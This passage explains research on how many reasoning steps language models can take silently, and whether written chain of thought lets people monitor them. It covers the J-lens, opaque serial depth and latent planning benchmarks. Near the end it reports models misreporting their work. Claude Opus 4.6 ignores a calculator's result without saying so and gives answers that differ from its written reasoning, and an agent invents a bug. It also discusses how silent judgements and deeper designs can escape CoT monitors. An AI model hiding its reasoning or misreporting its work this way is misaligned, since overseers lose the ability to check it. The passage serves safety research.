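To check that the model used the numbers at these depths, the group altered them without using the lens. To replace 21, for example, they averaged the activations over many prompts in which the first result had some other value, subtracted the average for prompts in which it was 21, and added the difference at a single layer. This changed the answer around layer 71 but had no effect at much earlier layers, or at much later ones, where the model already had 42. Replacing 42 worked around layer 79, and replacing 49 worked only in the last few layers.

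Swapping J-lens vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows what the model does next with each number. Replacing 21 with 63 changed the answer to 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 changed the answer to 70, which is 63 + 7.

The lens does not show every part of the calculation. It never showed the 2 but did show "doubled", and replacing "doubled" with "tripled" also gave 70. The model had apparently merged the multiplication sign and the 2 into one operation. Swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space. The evidence comes from one type of expression in Claude models, and Nanda's group could not reproduce the arithmetic findings on Qwen 3.6 27B.

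### A limit on steps and a limit on items

This calculation needs several steps but little storage, since the model can discard 4 and 17 once it has 21. Checking whether a list of 20 words contains a colour involves many items but hardly any steps that depend on one another.

Some tasks can be done in fewer steps by keeping more intermediate results. Adding eight numbers one at a time takes seven steps and requires keeping only a running total. Adding them in pairs takes three rounds but requires keeping four partial sums after the first round. A transformer can compute these sums at different positions in the text, so they don't all have to fit in one vector until attention brings them together.

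*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) estimates the limit on how many steps in a row a model can take silently. It breaks the network into simple operations with at most two inputs each, then measures depth as the number of operations on the longest path that does not pass through something readable, such as a written token. A neuron that adds four weighted inputs has a depth of 4, because it needs one round of multiplication, two of addition and one nonlinear function. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the depth is at most 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. These are upper bounds, because a shallower arrangement of operations might give the same outputs. Each operation is also elementary arithmetic, and a single step of reasoning may take hundreds of them.

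Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different set of operations and give an approximation for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L(4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d the ambient dimension and S the number of tokens in the text, with each logarithm rounded up. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and d = 4,096, so its depth on a text of 131,072 tokens is about 32 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 2,624. Doubling the number of layers would double the depth, but doubling d would raise it by only 5%. Widening a model therefore gives it more room for features but hardly any more sequential steps.

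### Holding a concept during a calculation

Storage and calculation may still compete with each other. Gurnee and colleagues told a model to copy an unrelated sentence while concentrating on two other things. These were either two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, or one concept and the value of 3² − 2. At tokens where one of the two was among the top ten J-lens readings, the group measured how often the other was there as well. For comparison, they took the second reading from a separate run in which the model had only that one thing to think about:

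| What the model had in mind | Both present at the same token | Expected if the two were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 46% | 53% |
| A concept and a calculation | 9% | 29% |

Two concepts hardly affected each other, but a concept and a calculation usually appeared at different tokens. In one example, fruit words appeared partway through "crookedly" and the calculation's answer appeared at the next word, "on". Spreading the work over the sentence kept the overall drop in performance fairly small. The answer reached the top five readings somewhere in the response on 72% of trials, down from 95% when the calculation was the only task.

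Calculation therefore seems to use more of the J-space than holding a concept does. But part of this effect could come from the use of ranks. A calculation brings in its own words, such as "nine", "equals" and "arithmetic", and these could push fruit words out of the top ten without weakening them. The group also measured only whether the answer appeared in the lens, not whether the model could report it. The calculation had only two steps, so it is unclear how the effect would grow with a longer one.

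### How many silent steps models manage

The clearest measurements come from *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026), which tests models on a network where several chains of equal length start from the same node. The prompt lists all the links and names the node at the end of one chain, and the model must name the first node on that chain without writing anything else. The chains look alike from the starting node, so the model has to trace the right one through all its links.

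Each model they trained saw chains of only one length and learned only from the correct final answer. The table gives the longest chains on which models did better than guessing:

| Model and method | Steps |
|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, no examples | 5 |
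| GPT-5.4, worked examples in the prompt | 7 |
| Best fine-tuned models, tested on longer chains than they had trained on | 8 |
| Models trained to write out each step | 20 (the most tested) |

The figures come from a lenient test, which a model passed if it did detectably better than chance for at least one number of chains. Even so, they show that silent planning improved slowly between a tiny transformer and GPT-5.4. Larger models handled many chains much better than long chains. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, so the newest models may do better.

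The number of layers probably did not limit how many steps these models could trace. Adding layers did not help the small transformer, and Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to trace at least 15 steps in one pass, nearly perfectly, when their training included both short and long chains. A model that sees only long chains gets no useful feedback until it can do every step, so it may never learn the method. That would explain why models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never rose above chance, although models trained on five could sometimes solve those lengths. When the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B failed on longer chains, 95% of its wrong answers were nodes on the right chain, as if it had traced the chain back and stopped too early.

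A model also doesn't need separate layers for every step in a problem. If the vector for each node in a chain first records the node one link back, the model can use these records to find the node two links back, then four, eight, 16 and 32. Five doublings would in principle cover a chain of 20 links. A network's depth limits how many sequential steps the shortest available method can take, and that method may be much shorter than the one a person would use.

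Models have made more progress on factual questions. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao proposed testing whether models could, by 2026, add uranium's atomic number to the mathematician Euler's age at death without written reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were right on all 128 attempts. The task takes few sequential steps, because a model can look up 92 and 76 in parallel and then add them.

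The older Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 also got it right every time if the prompt contained ten worked examples or repeated the problem five times. Repetition gives the model more positions to work in, and tokens in the second copy can draw on the whole question, but it adds no layers. Meaningless filler tokens could also provide extra positions for parallel work, but they would not lengthen the chain of steps. Information in a standard transformer moves up through the layers and forward to later positions, never back down to an earlier layer.

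Smaller models can struggle to plan even a short way ahead. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested five Qwen3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must work out "accountant" before it can choose correctly between "a" and "an". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded consistently.

### What writing a result down adds

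In the arithmetic example, 42 becomes available at about layer 79. A later position can retrieve it through attention, but only in the layers above that, which leaves about a fifth of the network for further computation. If the model writes "42", the number enters the next forward pass at the first layer, and every layer can use it. A model that writes 1,000 tokens runs through all its layers 1,000 times. Gurnee and colleagues describe this as reasoning of unlimited length with a narrow channel between passes.

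Writing also fixes a result at one value. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens showed 26 and 29 in nearby layers before the readout settled on 21. A written "21" records only that value, and it stays in the context for later steps to use. A written mistake stays there too, and later steps may build on it.

The experiment that removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position offers some evidence that written text can substitute for internal storage. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the removal hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance much more when the model had to answer directly than when it wrote out its working. The group concludes that the model had written down what it would otherwise have had to carry in the J-space.

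The result has two other possible explanations. Writing shortens the chain of silent steps before each token, so the model may have needed less computation as well as less storage. The method also did not delete the vectors for the ten most likely next words. It therefore leaves the vector for "21" in place when the model is about to write "21", but can delete it when the model is using 21 silently. To separate storage from computation, researchers could supply the intermediate results in the prompt, or let the model write them and then block attention to them.

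Other evidence suggests that written steps often help a model work out the answer. A different group, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), trained probes to measure how far ahead models plan while they reason in writing. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, they report that on tasks with several dependent steps, they could clearly read the final answer from the model's activations only near the end of the reasoning. Earlier activations sometimes contained a rough guess, but it was less accurate than the answer the same model gave when it had to reply at once. This fits the earlier finding that written steps greatly improved performance on running totals.

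### Reasoning that stays off the page

These findings support a common argument in AI safety that if hard reasoning needs more steps than a forward pass allows, a model has to write some of it down, where people can check it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, some planning problems have no shallow solution. Xu and colleagues cite research in which written reasoning tended to be faithful when a task required it.

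However, the argument covers only tasks in which each step depends on the one before and no shortcut exists. Other problems may be hard for people because they involve obscure facts or many separate cases, but a model may recall the facts or check the cases in parallel. Some steps also leave no trace in the J-space, as the first addition in the arithmetic example shows, so even a monitor that reads both the text and the J-lens could miss them.

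Training can teach a model to do silently some steps it previously had to write. One method, implicit chain of thought, trains a model on written steps and then gradually removes them. With this method, the small transformer in *The Depth Ceiling* learned to trace six links silently, twice its original limit, though only in networks with two chains. Sheffield and colleagues point out that such training does not change their measure of depth, because the model has as many layers as before. Two models with the same depth can therefore differ in how much they need to write.

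Gurnee and colleagues found a related effect in Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained it to write a reflection on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one. They then tested it, without asking for a reflection, on summarising work in which an AI agent had invented a software bug. Its dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-lens vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. The training had therefore put ideas from the written reflections into the model's silent processing, where in this case they were still readable with the lens.

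Written reasoning can also differ from what determines the answer. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly derived the correct answer to a geometry problem, 24, but then answered 48. In another, the researchers set a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention that it had disregarded the calculator's result. That decision takes very few steps, so a limit on depth would not force the model to write it down.

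A silent judgement can also last through a long answer, because later positions can retrieve it through attention or work it out again from the same text. The limit on depth therefore makes long silent calculations difficult but does much less to prevent short silent judgements, such as a suspicion that the task is a test.

### Designs that allow more silent steps

The argument also assumes that only text can carry a late result back to the first layer. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a design that removes this restriction:

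hₜ = f(eₜ ⊗ hₜ₋₁; C)

Here hₜ is the top layer's activation at step t, eₜ is the embedding of the token the model has just written, C is the stored context, f is the whole stack of layers and ⊗ is a learned way of combining two vectors. The token only scales the previous activation, which supplies the content. The model still writes text, but it can continue a silent calculation from one token to the next, so the longest silent chain grows with the length of the answer.

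A looped transformer is a milder change. It runs the same layers several times before each token, so running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as an ordinary model with 120. Depth has increased slowly in open models, so Sheffield and colleagues estimate that even doubling it would equal years of growth.

For other designs, the length of the longest silent path depends on whether people can read the model's intermediate states. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, revises a whole stretch of text over many passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that its longest silent path is up to 28.6 times as long as that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if those states are unreadable, but only 1.1 times as long if they are readable.

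Outsiders cannot check the depth of the leading closed models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Astra's written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear. They consider it possible that Astra is two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors, which may have been shallower than GPT-4, and that the added depth contributes to the difficulty.
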